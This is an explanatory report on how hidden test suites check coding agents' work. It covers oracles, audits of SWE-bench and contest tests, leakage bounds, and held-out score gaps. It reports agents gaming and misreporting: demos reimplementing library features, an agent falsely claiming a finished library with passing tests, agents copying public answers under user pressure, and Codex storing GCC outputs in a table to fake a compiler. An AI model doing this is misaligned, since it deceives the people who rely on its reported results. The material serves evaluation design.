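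In a newer study, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used the same agent's instructions with Claude Opus 5 to test larger programs such as databases and compilers. They reported 180 faults in ten programs, of which 156 were wrong results and 24 were crashes, hangs or similar errors. By the time of writing, maintainers had confirmed 65 previously unreported faults and rejected 3 reports.

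One of these faults was in cronnext, a program that lists when a scheduled job will run within a given time window. The agent's test generated random schedules and random windows of up to five days, then compared the listed times with those from a 92-line model that the agent had written of the manual. A job set for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, should not run on a Monday, but cronnext also listed midnight on Monday when the window began on a Sunday.

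A model had already filtered the 180 reports, and a person had checked them. Unfiltered failures were much less reliable. In a separate sample of 30 from the agent's tests, Naziri and colleagues judged only 9 to be real faults. A firm that used unchecked property tests to accept or reject work would therefore risk many false rejections.

Revising a test to remove false alarms can also hide real failures. While testing a function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the agent found and reported a failure for calls with no dimensions to rearrange. Its final test no longer generated such calls, so anyone who ran only that test would have seen it pass. Naziri and colleagues recommend that such tools record the inputs they exclude. If a hidden test comes with that record, the firm can check each exclusion against its specification.

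## Where do the expected answers come from, and how are the hidden tests themselves checked?

Testers need a way to tell whether the program's count is correct for each event history a generator produces. They can check properties or use one of several other methods, which differ in how much work they take and in how likely they are to be wrong in the same cases as the code.

| Source of the answer | Cost | Errors it can share with the code |
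|---|---|---|
| A person works it out | Minutes for every case | Misreadings of the specification |
| An existing reference implementation | Little if the firm already has one, otherwise as much as the work itself | Old bugs, if the agent copied the old behaviour |
| A slow, simple program | A few lines of code, but it can't handle large inputs | Misreadings, but not faults in the shortcuts that make code fast |
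| Agreement among separate solutions | Several complete programs | Mistakes that many authors make |
| A property | Some thought for each rule, then almost nothing per input | Misreadings, and any wrong output that still obeys the rule |
| A metamorphic relation | The same, plus a second run of the program | Any error that affects both runs equally |

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest asking what a tester would cite to defend a verdict. An expected value, such as a count of 2, may come from the specification, an old program or a model's guess, and the assertion looks the same in every case. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model wrote the oracle or acted as one. Just over half of the oracles were used without any specification, so a tester couldn't settle a dispute about those verdicts by quoting a requirement.

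### Comparing the code with other programs

The short `report` function from the section on time windows is slow and simple. A tester can run it on thousands of small histories and use its results as the expected answers for a faster version. This is a form of differential testing, which compares two programs' outputs, as in the previous section.

The simple program and the agent's code can still contain the same misreading of the specification. Whoever writes the simple program should therefore work from the specification without seeing the agent's code, as should whoever writes the tests.

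A firm replacing an old billing system can easily compare new bills with old ones, but then the old system's bugs become required behaviour. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around 165 command-line applications and treated each existing program as correct. They had to remove tests that expected a program to crash at a particular line of its source code, and they acknowledge that subtler bugs may remain.

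When several programs agree on an answer, the agreement is stronger evidence the more independent the programs are. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed reference as strongest, followed by a comparison of existing programs, and then agreement among programs that one model wrote. They argue for this order on conceptual grounds and didn't measure it, but it fits the earlier evidence that models tend to make the same mistakes.

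### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation lets a tester check outputs without knowing the right answers. For example, adding the same number of seconds to every timestamp and to the query time must not change a windowed count. The test below uses the generator and the `count` function from the previous section.

```python
@given(histories(), st.integers(1, 59))
def test_shift(history, s):
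    events, t = history
    later = [Event(e.id, e.time + s, e.value) for e in events]
    assert count(later, t + s) == count(events, t)
```

The faulty program counts only events in the current calendar minute. With events at 59 and 61 seconds and a query at 62, it reports 1. If everything happens 50 seconds later, it reports 2, because both events now fall in the same minute. The two results can't both be right, so the tester knows the program is wrong without working out the correct count. A shift of exactly 60 seconds would give 1 both times, so the test uses shorter shifts.

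The relation misses errors that affect both runs equally. A program that wrongly includes events exactly 60 seconds old also includes them after the shift, and a program that always returns 0 passes too. A few answers worked out by hand would catch both.

*Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a reissue of the 1998 report that introduced the method, proposes building new tests from ones the program has already passed, because a passing test can still lead to an input that exposes an error. The new tests check relations between the outputs for different inputs, and finding those relations is the main work. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) notes that testers have to identify them by hand from their knowledge of the program and can miss important ones. Each relation must also follow from the specification. For example, shifting every timestamp by an hour can correctly change a total per calendar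 day by moving some entries to a different day.

### An audit of official test suites

Programming-contest sites use hidden tests to decide which programs are correct. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for faulty programs that had passed the official tests of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site.

Xie and colleagues gave coding agents the statement of each problem and one human solution. The agents then built suites of up to 50 inputs meant to break faulty programs, without seeing the official tests or the submissions under audit. The five agents were Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers ran the finished suites on 20,375 accepted submissions to 106 problems.

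An unexpected output wasn't enough to declare a submission faulty. Each finding had to survive three checks.

- Eight accepted human solutions, including the one the agent had seen, supplied the expected output.
- Brute-force solutions, which try every possibility, settled disputes about that output.
- A validator confirmed that the problem statement allowed the input. A model wrote the validator from the statement alone, and it had to accept every official input and reject an empty one.

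Codex's suites initially flagged 746 submissions for wrong answers or crashes that the official tests had missed. The official tests had already stopped 10 of these for running too slowly, and 7 didn't fail consistently. In another 125 cases, a vote among 80 accepted submissions overruled the eight reference solutions, and 15 more differed only by acceptable rounding. Excluding these left 589 faulty programs, or 2.9% of the submissions audited, which went into a public ledger. The ledger covers 74 of the problems and contains 545 wrong answers and 44 crashes. The five agents together found 906 faulty programs.

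The corrections show how each kind of oracle can fail. Of the 125 overruled cases, 123 came from a single problem, so the eight solutions were usually reliable but could be wrong together. In another problem, a solver that a model had written separately to recheck the findings was based on the same misreading of the statement as the faulty submissions, and brute force exposed the mistake. The legality check had a larger effect. Across the five agents, it removed 1,094 submissions that had failed only on inputs the problem didn't allow, more than the 906 that survived.

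Eight references were probably more than necessary. When Xie and colleagues rescored the 589 findings, all of them held up with three references and 92.5% held up with one. This doesn't show how many false findings would get through with fewer references, because the 589 had already passed every check.

The agents' suites did not replace the official ones. Of 26,682 faulty submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6%, the agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, depending on the agent, and random inputs caught 82.7%. These figures leave out programs that failed only because they were too slow. The official tests also rejected 1,136 submissions that Codex's suites missed.

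In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues used 41 newer problems from Codeforces, another contest site. The full official tests for these problems were not available. With up to 50 inputs per problem, Claude Code's test suites caught 95.2% of 63 faulty programs, compared with 80.9% for the best existing method that the team reproduced. The 63 include only programs that at least one method had caught, so both percentages would be lower if faulty programs that every method missed were also counted.

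Contest problems are unusually easy to audit this way. The ones used here had one right output for each input, and many people had already solved them. A firm that orders new software has no accepted solutions to compare against, but it could commission one or two simple versions of the parts where a mistake would be expensive.

### Tests that reject correct work

A false rejection can do as much damage as a false pass. An agent told that its correct code failed may change the code until the wrong test passes, and people who see several such failures may start to ignore the suite.

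In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of 138 tasks had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It chose those tasks because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation, as in the pylint example. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the task didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. One task from sympy, a mathematics library, described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

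The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were selected because o3 failed them. Faulty tests can cause a model to fail, so this selection favored tasks with faulty tests. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500, since the unaudited tasks may contain more.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%. Some of these tasks had the opposite fault: their tests were too weak. The engineers named that as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review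 in 4.1%.

OpenAI did both audits, and it has some interest in blaming the tests because its models compete on these benchmarks. But it had also created SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, so in each case it was correcting itself. Other researchers have also found many faulty tests. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. More than half of those changes concerned the grading setup, but in 141 tasks the main fault was a requirement that the instructions didn't state. Their check isn't fully independent either, since several of them work at Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark.

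Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Each model read a task's specification and tests, and judged whether every correct fix by a competent developer would pass. The pair flagged a task when both models judged that some correct fixes would fail, which happened for 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks with known labels from SWE-bench and its successors, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests, though these were clear cases.

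Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so for comparison they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tests now passed. This suggests that many of the newly accepted patches on flagged tasks were probably correct, but not necessarily all of them. One loosened test for pylint accepted any absolute path that mentioned pylint, including wrong ones.

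Stricter tests can reject correct patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, about 20%. In one Django task, 25 patches failed a new test because they didn't convert a numeric password to text. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so it is debatable whether that test is fair. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests, found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference fix, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation.

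### Checking a suite before using it

Most of these faults are cheap to look for before an agent's work arrives. The procedure below combines checks from several of the studies.

1. Trace every assertion to a sentence of the specification. Mark it as stated, settled by convention or open. For each open one, try to describe a reasonable program that would fail it.
2. Run a correct program. It should pass every test.
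3. Run a second correct program, built differently by someone who has read only the specification. It should pass too.
4. Run an empty program and a hardcoded one that stores the answers to the visible tests. The suite should reject both.
5. Run a set of mutants, each with one deliberate fault. The suite should reject every one.
6. Repeat the runs of the correct programs, and fix or remove any test whose result changes.

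As an example, here is a small hidden suite for the windowed count.

- Test A has events at 59 and 61 and a query at 62, and expects a count of 2.
- Test B has an event at 0 and a query at 60, and expects a count of 0.
- Test C has an event at 50 followed by a late arrival from second 5, with a query at 70, and expects a count of 1.
- Test D has an event at 10 with value 10, which arrives twice, and another at 20 with value 40. The query is at 40, and the test expects a count of 2 and a mean of 25.

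The last eight programs in the table are mutants, with the faults listed in the section on time windows.

| Program | Should pass the suite? | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the whole list | Yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Searches a sorted list, mean of 0 if the window is empty | Yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Empty: always returns a count of 0 | No | fail | pass | fail | fail |
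| Hardcoded: knows the visible example, otherwise returns 0 | No | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Counts the calendar minute | No | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Includes an event exactly 60 seconds old | No | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Includes events later than t | No | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Removes old events only from the front of the queue | No | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Removes old events only when a new one arrives | No | pass | fail | fail | pass |
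| Averages the averages of groups | No | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Counts repeated ids | No | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Divides by the count without checking for zero | No | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The share of mutants that fail at least one test is called the mutation score. Here it is

6 ÷ 8 = 75%

The two survivors show which tests are missing. A test with an event after the query time would catch the first. A test that averages more than two events is needed to catch the second, because the mean of two events is the same however the program groups them.

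The empty program passes test B, but this isn't a problem because it fails the other three tests. The second correct program helps catch tests that require more than the specification does. The specification doesn't define the mean of an empty window, so test B would be wrong if it also required the mean to be `None`. The second correct program would reveal this mistake by failing the test. The first would not, because it returns `None`.

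Some mutants are not faulty. Changing "later than t − 60" to "at or after t − 59" makes no difference if every timestamp is a whole second, so no fair test can catch the change, and the mutant shouldn't count towards the score. If timestamps can include fractions of a second, the change is a real fault, because the program would leave out an event 59.5 seconds old.

Dan and colleagues applied several of these steps to the final 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. In every task, the reference solution passed the hidden tests and an empty patch failed them. When engineers edited a task's instructions after the audits, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote an implementation from the new instructions. They kept the edit only if that implementation passed the hidden tests.

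Unstable tests cause false rejections at random, for example when a test reads the real clock and runs just before midnight. Egashira and colleagues ran every test three times on the reference program and dropped any whose result changed. Three runs are enough to find very unstable tests, but they have only about a 14% chance of catching a test that fails 5% of the time. Sixty runs would raise that chance to about 95%.

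### Valid tests can still be weak

TestSuiteBench shows that the second step proves little on its own. Egashira and colleagues gave six coding agents a detailed specification for each application and asked for a complete test suite. They also prepared an average of 74 mutants per application, each of which broke one requirement.

Claude Opus 5 wrote the best tests. The reference program passed 96.1% of them, but they caught only 55.5% of the mutants. For GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, the figures were 94.4% and 37.7%. Letting Sol run the reference program raised the pass rate to 98.4% but the share of mutants caught to only 38.1%, so uncertainty about the right answers doesn't explain why its tests missed most of the mutants.

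The suites often left out combinations of inputs. One application had to accept several files at once, and its mutant ignored the second file. Sol missed the fault because it tested the command with only one file, while Opus tested it with two. Other tests checked the output too loosely. When a mutant produced a setup script for the wrong command-line shell, Opus checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, so the faulty script passed.

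Human-written tests miss faults too. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified caught 77.1% of 1,962 mutants of code that agents had patched.

A mutation score also depends on the mutants. In one trial, a model that wasn't told to change the program's logic sometimes copied values from a known test into the mutant. One such mutant failed only on the exact three website names in that test. A test with different names couldn't catch it, even if it checked the same requirement well. Mutants should therefore break a rule for every input the rule covers.

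If one person writes the tests, the correct program and the mutants, the same misreading can affect all three. The second correct program offers some protection, but only if someone else writes it.

### Requirements the specification doesn't state

Some expectations are fair even though nobody wrote them down. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI distinguished between ambiguity that an agent can resolve by studying nearby code, and requirements that it had no reasonable way to infer. Aggarwal and Hu treat a detail as settled if the specification states it or leaves only one reasonable choice.

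If every existing function in the firm's code raises the same error when it can't read its input, a hidden test can fairly expect the new invoice function to raise it too. If half of the functions return `None` instead, the test should accept either behavior until the firm chooses one. The agent must also be able to see any convention a test relies on, so a test can't enforce one that developers agreed on only in a private discussion.

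A hidden test can reject a fix that is consistent with the existing code. One Django issue is about a date widget that crashes when someone submits a very large year. The hidden test requires the widget to return the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values would stop the crash and match how the widget treats other invalid dates, but it would fail the test.

When a reasonable program follows the specification and still fails, the firm should correct the specification or the test and not count the failure against the agent. One sign of such a fault is that separate implementers fail the same assertion in the same way. In a SWE-Bench Pro task about listing installed Mac applications, two agents reported "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the hidden test expected "Sample". Dan and colleagues added a sentence saying to remove the ".app" ending. No agent had solved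 the task before the change, but all five systems they tried afterward did. Someone still has to reread the specification, though, because agents that fail in the same way may share a misreading.

Dan and colleagues corrected instructions but did not change hidden tests to agree with them, and they discarded tasks whose tests were wrong. That makes sense for a benchmark, where a weaker test would change what the scores measure. A firm can fix a wrong test, as long as it decides the right behaviour without taking the agent's output as the answer. Agents may also resort to hardcoding if a problem is left ambiguous, as some did in EvilGenie.

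A corrected specification should state the missing rule without copying the test's input and expected value. Dan and colleagues had to repair 18 tasks whose instructions gave away details of the solution or the tests. For the Mac applications, the specification only needs to include "remove the .app ending", and the tester can check the rule with an application name the agent has never seen.

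## How much can the agent learn from the hidden tests before they stop being a check?

When a firm corrects its specification after a failed hidden test, the agent learns something about that test, even if the correction leaves out the test's input. The agent also learns from every result the firm shares with it. It can use this information to fix real faults, or to pass the hidden tests without meeting the specification.

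Suppose the invoice function still can't read commas, and one of the firm's ten hidden tests includes a comma. The firm can choose how much to tell the agent about the failure.

| The agent learns | Example | How it helps | How the suite becomes a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No reply | It doesn't | It doesn't |
| Pass or fail | "Rejected" | The agent knows to look again | It can keep submitting guesses |
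| A score | "9 of 10 passed" | It can see whether a change was an improvement | It can keep any change that raises the score |
| Names of failed tests | "Failed: thousands separator" | It knows which rule to reread | It can neglect anything without a named test |
| Failing inputs | "$2,300.00" should give 230000 | It can reproduce the fault | It can add a special case for that amount |

Benchmarks differ in how much they reveal to the agent about hidden test results. In *BackendForge* (2026), where agents build backend services, an agent can request a run of the hidden suite but learns only whether its work passed and, if not, whether it failed during the build, startup or tests. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tried programming-contest feedback, which gave the agent a verdict, a test number and a score out of 100. In one version, the agent could revise its program up to eight times and only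 its best score was kept, so a lucky change counted as much as a real fix.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, is close to the other extreme. After a failed first attempt, the agent sees which check failed, the expected value and the value its program produced. This is about what a developer would want in a bug report, but it means the test case is no longer hidden from the agent.

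### How quickly the check weakens

If the agent learns nothing about n random hidden inputs, a program with failure rate e passes them all with probability (1 − e)^n. With a failure rate of 5% and 200 inputs, that probability is about 0.004%.

Now suppose the firm keeps the same 200 inputs and, after each attempt, tells the agent whether the new version passed more tests than the previous one. The agent can use each answer to choose what it tries next. Because each answer is yes or no, k answers can lead to at most 2^k different programs.

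Each of those programs depends only on the agent and on a possible series of answers, so in principle someone could list them all before the firm drew any inputs. Each program on the list with a failure rate of at least e would then pass with probability at most (1 − e)^n. The chance that any of them passes is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most

2^k × (1 − e)^n

After ten answers, the limit for the example is 1,024 times the original figure, or about 3.6%. After 15 answers, it exceeds 100% and is no longer useful. The firm would need about 14 more hidden inputs to offset each extra answer.

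By the same reasoning, the earlier 3/n limit on the failure rate rises to roughly (3 + 0.7k)/n after k answers. For 200 inputs, ten answers raise the limit from 1.5% to 5%.

A plain rejection tells the agent much less. If the firm says only "rejected" and stops at the first pass, every attempt before the last gets the same answer, so the agent can submit only one sequence of programs. If it passes after k rejections, it has tried k + 1 programs, and the chance that a faulty one got through is at most (k + 1) × (1 − e)^n. Even after 100 rejections, this limit is only about 0.35%.

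The agent can learn much more from scores. The number of tests passed out of 200 can take 201 values, so the limit is about 0.7% after one score and over 100% after two. If the agent gets a separate verdict for each test, the limit is useless after one report.

| What the firm returns after each attempt | Limit after 1 reply | After 2 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rejected", stopping at the first pass | 0.007% | 0.011% | 0.04% |
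| A yes or no that can go either way | 0.007% | 0.014% | 3.6% |
| The number of tests passed | 0.7% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| A verdict for each test | Over 100% | Over 100% | Over 100% |

These limits apply only if the inputs are independent random draws from the same source that defines the failure rate, so they don't apply to a suite with one hand-picked test per rule. The expected results must also be correct, and the firm must count everything the agent learns, including error messages, running times and remarks from staff.

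The calculation is also for the worst case, in which an agent uses the answers only to find a faulty program that happens to pass. An agent that responds to a rejection by rereading the specification will probably end up with a better program.

### What machine learning competitions show

The counting argument comes from research on reusing held-out data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that if an analyst's earlier results fit into k bits (k yes-or-no answers), the chance of being misled grows by a factor of at most 2^k. Their method for reusing held-out data usually returns one bit, which confirms that a result on the training data also holds on the held-out data. The analyst gets a number, with random noise added, only when the two disagree.

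Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied similar reasoning to Kaggle, a website where competitors submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They showed that a competitor could climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the problem. The competitor submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least as well as chance, and combines them by majority vote. Blum and Hardt simulated this with lists of 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The combined list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

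Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it clearly beats the competitor's previous best. Most submissions then get the same reply as the one before, so a competitor has far fewer possible sequences of replies to exploit.

Honest competitors may overfit very little even without the Ladder. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting to the public data in 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition. Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit and uses separate private data for the final ranking, so the teams had less opportunity and less reason to tune their submissions to the public score. A coding agent that can run a test suite a hundred times in an afternoon has more opportunity to tune its work to the tests.

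### What agents built when they could run the tests

In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) let agents run hidden tests but showed them only each test's name and whether it passed. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, as a reusable library for the web framework Angular. The original code, written for another web framework, React, was the specification and passed all 222 hidden tests.

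A component library does nothing visible until an application uses it, so the tests ran in a browser on a demo application. The agent was GitHub's Copilot CLI, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. In one condition, the agent could not run the tests. In the second, it could run them but was told to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it could run them under looser instructions without that warning. Each model had three runs in each condition, for a total of 18.

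| Access to the tests | Model | Scores out of 222 | Runs where the demo replaced part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| With the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| With the warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
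| Without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The agents without access wrote real but incomplete libraries. They tested their work with small unit tests, which missed much of what happens when someone clicks, drags or types. One agent considered a fuller test in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough.

Of the 12 runs with access to the suite, 11 scored 221 or 222. The agent in the twelfth never ran the suite, and its library scored 161, about the same as the libraries written without access.

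Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo got four features from the library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. In 7 of the 12 runs, the demo contained its own version of at least one feature. In 12 cases across those runs, the library had a version that the demo never used, and in another 8 it had no working version. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, and reported that it had implemented the reusable parts and that the tests passed.

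To confirm that the code was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced it with code that did nothing and reran the feature's tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change made 12 of the 29 fail in a Claude run whose demo used its library. Test results stayed the same in all 12 cases of unused code, and tests failed in all three cases where the demo relied on the library.

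This differs from hardcoding because the demos actually sorted rows and resized columns. But the task required a reusable library, and the tests checked only the demo. In the library a customer would have installed, those features would have been missing, broken, or not covered by any hidden test. A firm in this position should write its own small application that uses the delivered library and run the hidden tests on that.

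Ma and colleagues had to do this for the runs without access, because those agents delivered no demo that the tests could use. The table's scores from 148 to 189 therefore measure libraries, while those of 221 and 222 measure demos. The researchers' own applications could also affect a score. One application at first supplied a feature that the library lacked, and removing that feature lowered the run's score from 170 to 148.

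The study covers one task and one coding tool, with three runs per combination. The two sets of instructions for agents with access differed in several ways, so the warning may not be why Claude did better with it. Ma and colleagues leave open how common the problem is, and they didn't test weaker feedback, such as a count of passed tests or a single verdict at the end.

### What agents did when they could see the answers

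In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that train a machine-learning model, for example to predict house prices or classify images. The agents' workspace contained training data and a public evaluation file that included the correct answers. A second evaluation set stayed private. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one.

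In a small first experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 predicted a yes-or-no label from census data. All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public set but averaged about 81% on the private set.

The main experiment tested 13 models on 34 tasks, for a total of 1,326 runs. Chen and colleagues counted a run as exploitative if the agent used the public answers as a shortcut, usually by copying them into its predictions or training on them. They found 403 such runs, about 30% of the total, though the paper's conclusion gives the number as 462. A language model judged the runs. It agreed with human reviewers on 92% of a sample, and most of its errors were missed cases. Models that did better on the private sets also exploited the public answers more often.

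The gap between public and private scores varied greatly. On a task that required locating old Japanese characters in images, Claude Opus 4.6 copied the public answers and got a perfect public score and a private score of zero. On a task that required converting written Russian into its spoken form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also used the public answers, but it scored 1.00 in public and 0.97 in private. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the agent ignored the answers.

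Chen and colleagues then varied the tone of the user's messages on three tasks with four models, which gave 12 runs per tone.

| User's tone | Average round of first exploitation | Runs with exploitation by round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 19.67 | 25.0% |
| Firm | 8.17 | 58.3% |
| Urgent | 4.08 | 75.0% |
| Abusive | 12.17 | 41.7% |

Exploitation began much earlier when users applied urgent pressure than when they were encouraging, but abuse didn't make it begin even earlier. Pressure didn't improve the underlying work. On the private data, agents with an encouraging user ranked highest and those with an abusive user ranked lowest.

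Instructions also had a large effect. On the same three tasks, every run exploited the answers under the usual instructions. The share fell to 75% when the instructions described the public data as a held-out test, and to 8.3%, or one run in 12, when they explicitly forbade using the answers for training, tuning or direct prediction. The wording probably mattered because the weaker version left room for interpretation. Given that version, Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the answers but still copied them into its predictions.

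These rates are relevant to visible tests and to hidden suites that leak, but not to tests that are actually hidden, because the agent can't read the answers. An explicit prohibition takes almost no effort to add and is worth including, but 12 runs are too few to justify relying on it. Keeping the answers out of the workspace is safer.

### Does withholding feedback leave faults unrepaired?

The agent probably won't fix a failure it never hears about. In the experiments described earlier, a bare notice that verification had failed helped Cuadron and Gupta's agents complete more chains of requests, and the agents that Wang and colleagues tested repaired most of the earlier errors they noticed.

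But telling an agent only whether it passed or failed often isn't enough. This feedback helped in *BackendForge*, yet the model tested still failed 49 of 56 tasks. In one of them, the agent submitted its work after its ninth failure at the testing stage, although it could have requested more runs. An agent that has already tried the obvious repairs may need to know what went wrong.

Visible tests can provide that detail, but only for the faults they cover. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones, depending on the method used to write the code. One program that checked web addresses passed every visible test but failed hidden tests on addresses with several levels of subdomain. In another set, all 55 programs passed the visible tests, so the agent had no reason to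 revise them, but five failed the hidden tests.

The objection therefore seems right for a firm that wants working software. A benchmark can withhold every result because it measures what agents do unaided, but a firm gains little from knowing about a fault that nobody repairs. The firm can give the agent detailed feedback on some tests as long as it uses other tests to decide whether to accept the work.

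### Keeping the suite useful

The firm should run the hidden tests outside the agent's workspace, on the version it will receive. Cuadron and Gupta's grader ran in a container, a separate isolated environment, and could access only the code the agent had committed. The delivered program still receives each test input and could save it or send it elsewhere, so the firm should block the test environment's access to outside networks and delete the environment after the tests. The firm should also check error messages and logs before anyone passes them on, because they often contain the input.

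If a generator produces the tests, the firm can draw fresh inputs for every delivery, and the agent can't work out from the old inputs which new ones will come up. The chance that a faulty version passes in any of k + 1 deliveries is then at most (k + 1) × (1 − e)^n, however much the firm revealed after earlier failures. But the agent may have learned what kinds of input the generator tends to produce, and new draws won't test a rule that the generator doesn't cover.

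Handwritten tests are harder to replace, so the firm should keep a final set and use it only once, after the agent has finished responding to feedback. Kaggle's private data serves the same purpose. If the work fails and the firm tells the agent why, the next version needs a new final set.

Whenever the firm discloses a failing case, it should move that case into the visible suite, where it helps the agent make the repair and later works as a regression test. The firm then needs a new hidden test of the same rule. If it reveals "$2,300.00", it could use "$14,075.50" as the replacement, and perhaps add a credit with a comma in case the agent repairs only positive amounts.

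Finally, the firm should log every run of the hidden suite, including the version of the code, the tests or random seed, and exactly what it told the agent. The log must include runs by every agent that works on the task. If ten agents each submit a program and the firm accepts one that passes, there have been ten chances for a faulty program to pass. Similarly, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), when competitors have several accounts, the amount of hidden data that the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

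The log should also include what people tell the agent. An employee who writes "it still can't read commas" reveals far more than a rejection would, even if no test result leaves the firm's system.

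## What have held-out tests caught, and what have they missed?

When an agent can work towards the visible tests but learns nothing about the hidden ones, the gap between its scores on the two sets shows how much the visible score overstates the quality of the work. Zhao and colleagues measured this gap in SpecBench, using programs much larger than most benchmarks require.

### How visible scores hold up on large programs

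SpecBench has 30 tasks, which range from a parser for the data format JSON to an operating-system kernel. The reference implementations have between 1,500 and 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets the specification, starter code with unfinished functions and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run while it works. An average of 93 hidden tests then combine the features that the visible tests check one at a time. The gap is

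gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent for improvements and decided which version to build on. Over roughly 2,000 runs, the agents almost always came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, whichever of three search methods the outer program used.

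Larger programs had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which nine runs in ten don't exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to the gap on any single task.

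More work on the same program didn't reliably close the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst gaps often widened in later steps.

The most extreme case came from the C compiler task. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Instead of writing one, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its submission recognized each of those programs and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

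The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program picked versions by their visible scores, so it kept the table, which scored 97%, and dropped the compiler. A person who saw only the visible scores would probably have done the same. Ten hidden tests drawn at random would almost certainly have reversed the choice, because the chance that the compiler fails all ten is about 0.4% (0.57^10).

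The SQL database task shows a more common failure. One agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part worked alone, but when a hidden test joined employees to departments and grouped the result by a column from the join, the grouping code couldn't find that column. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine percentage points, and the 65-point gap represents about seven failures.

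### What richer visible tests changed

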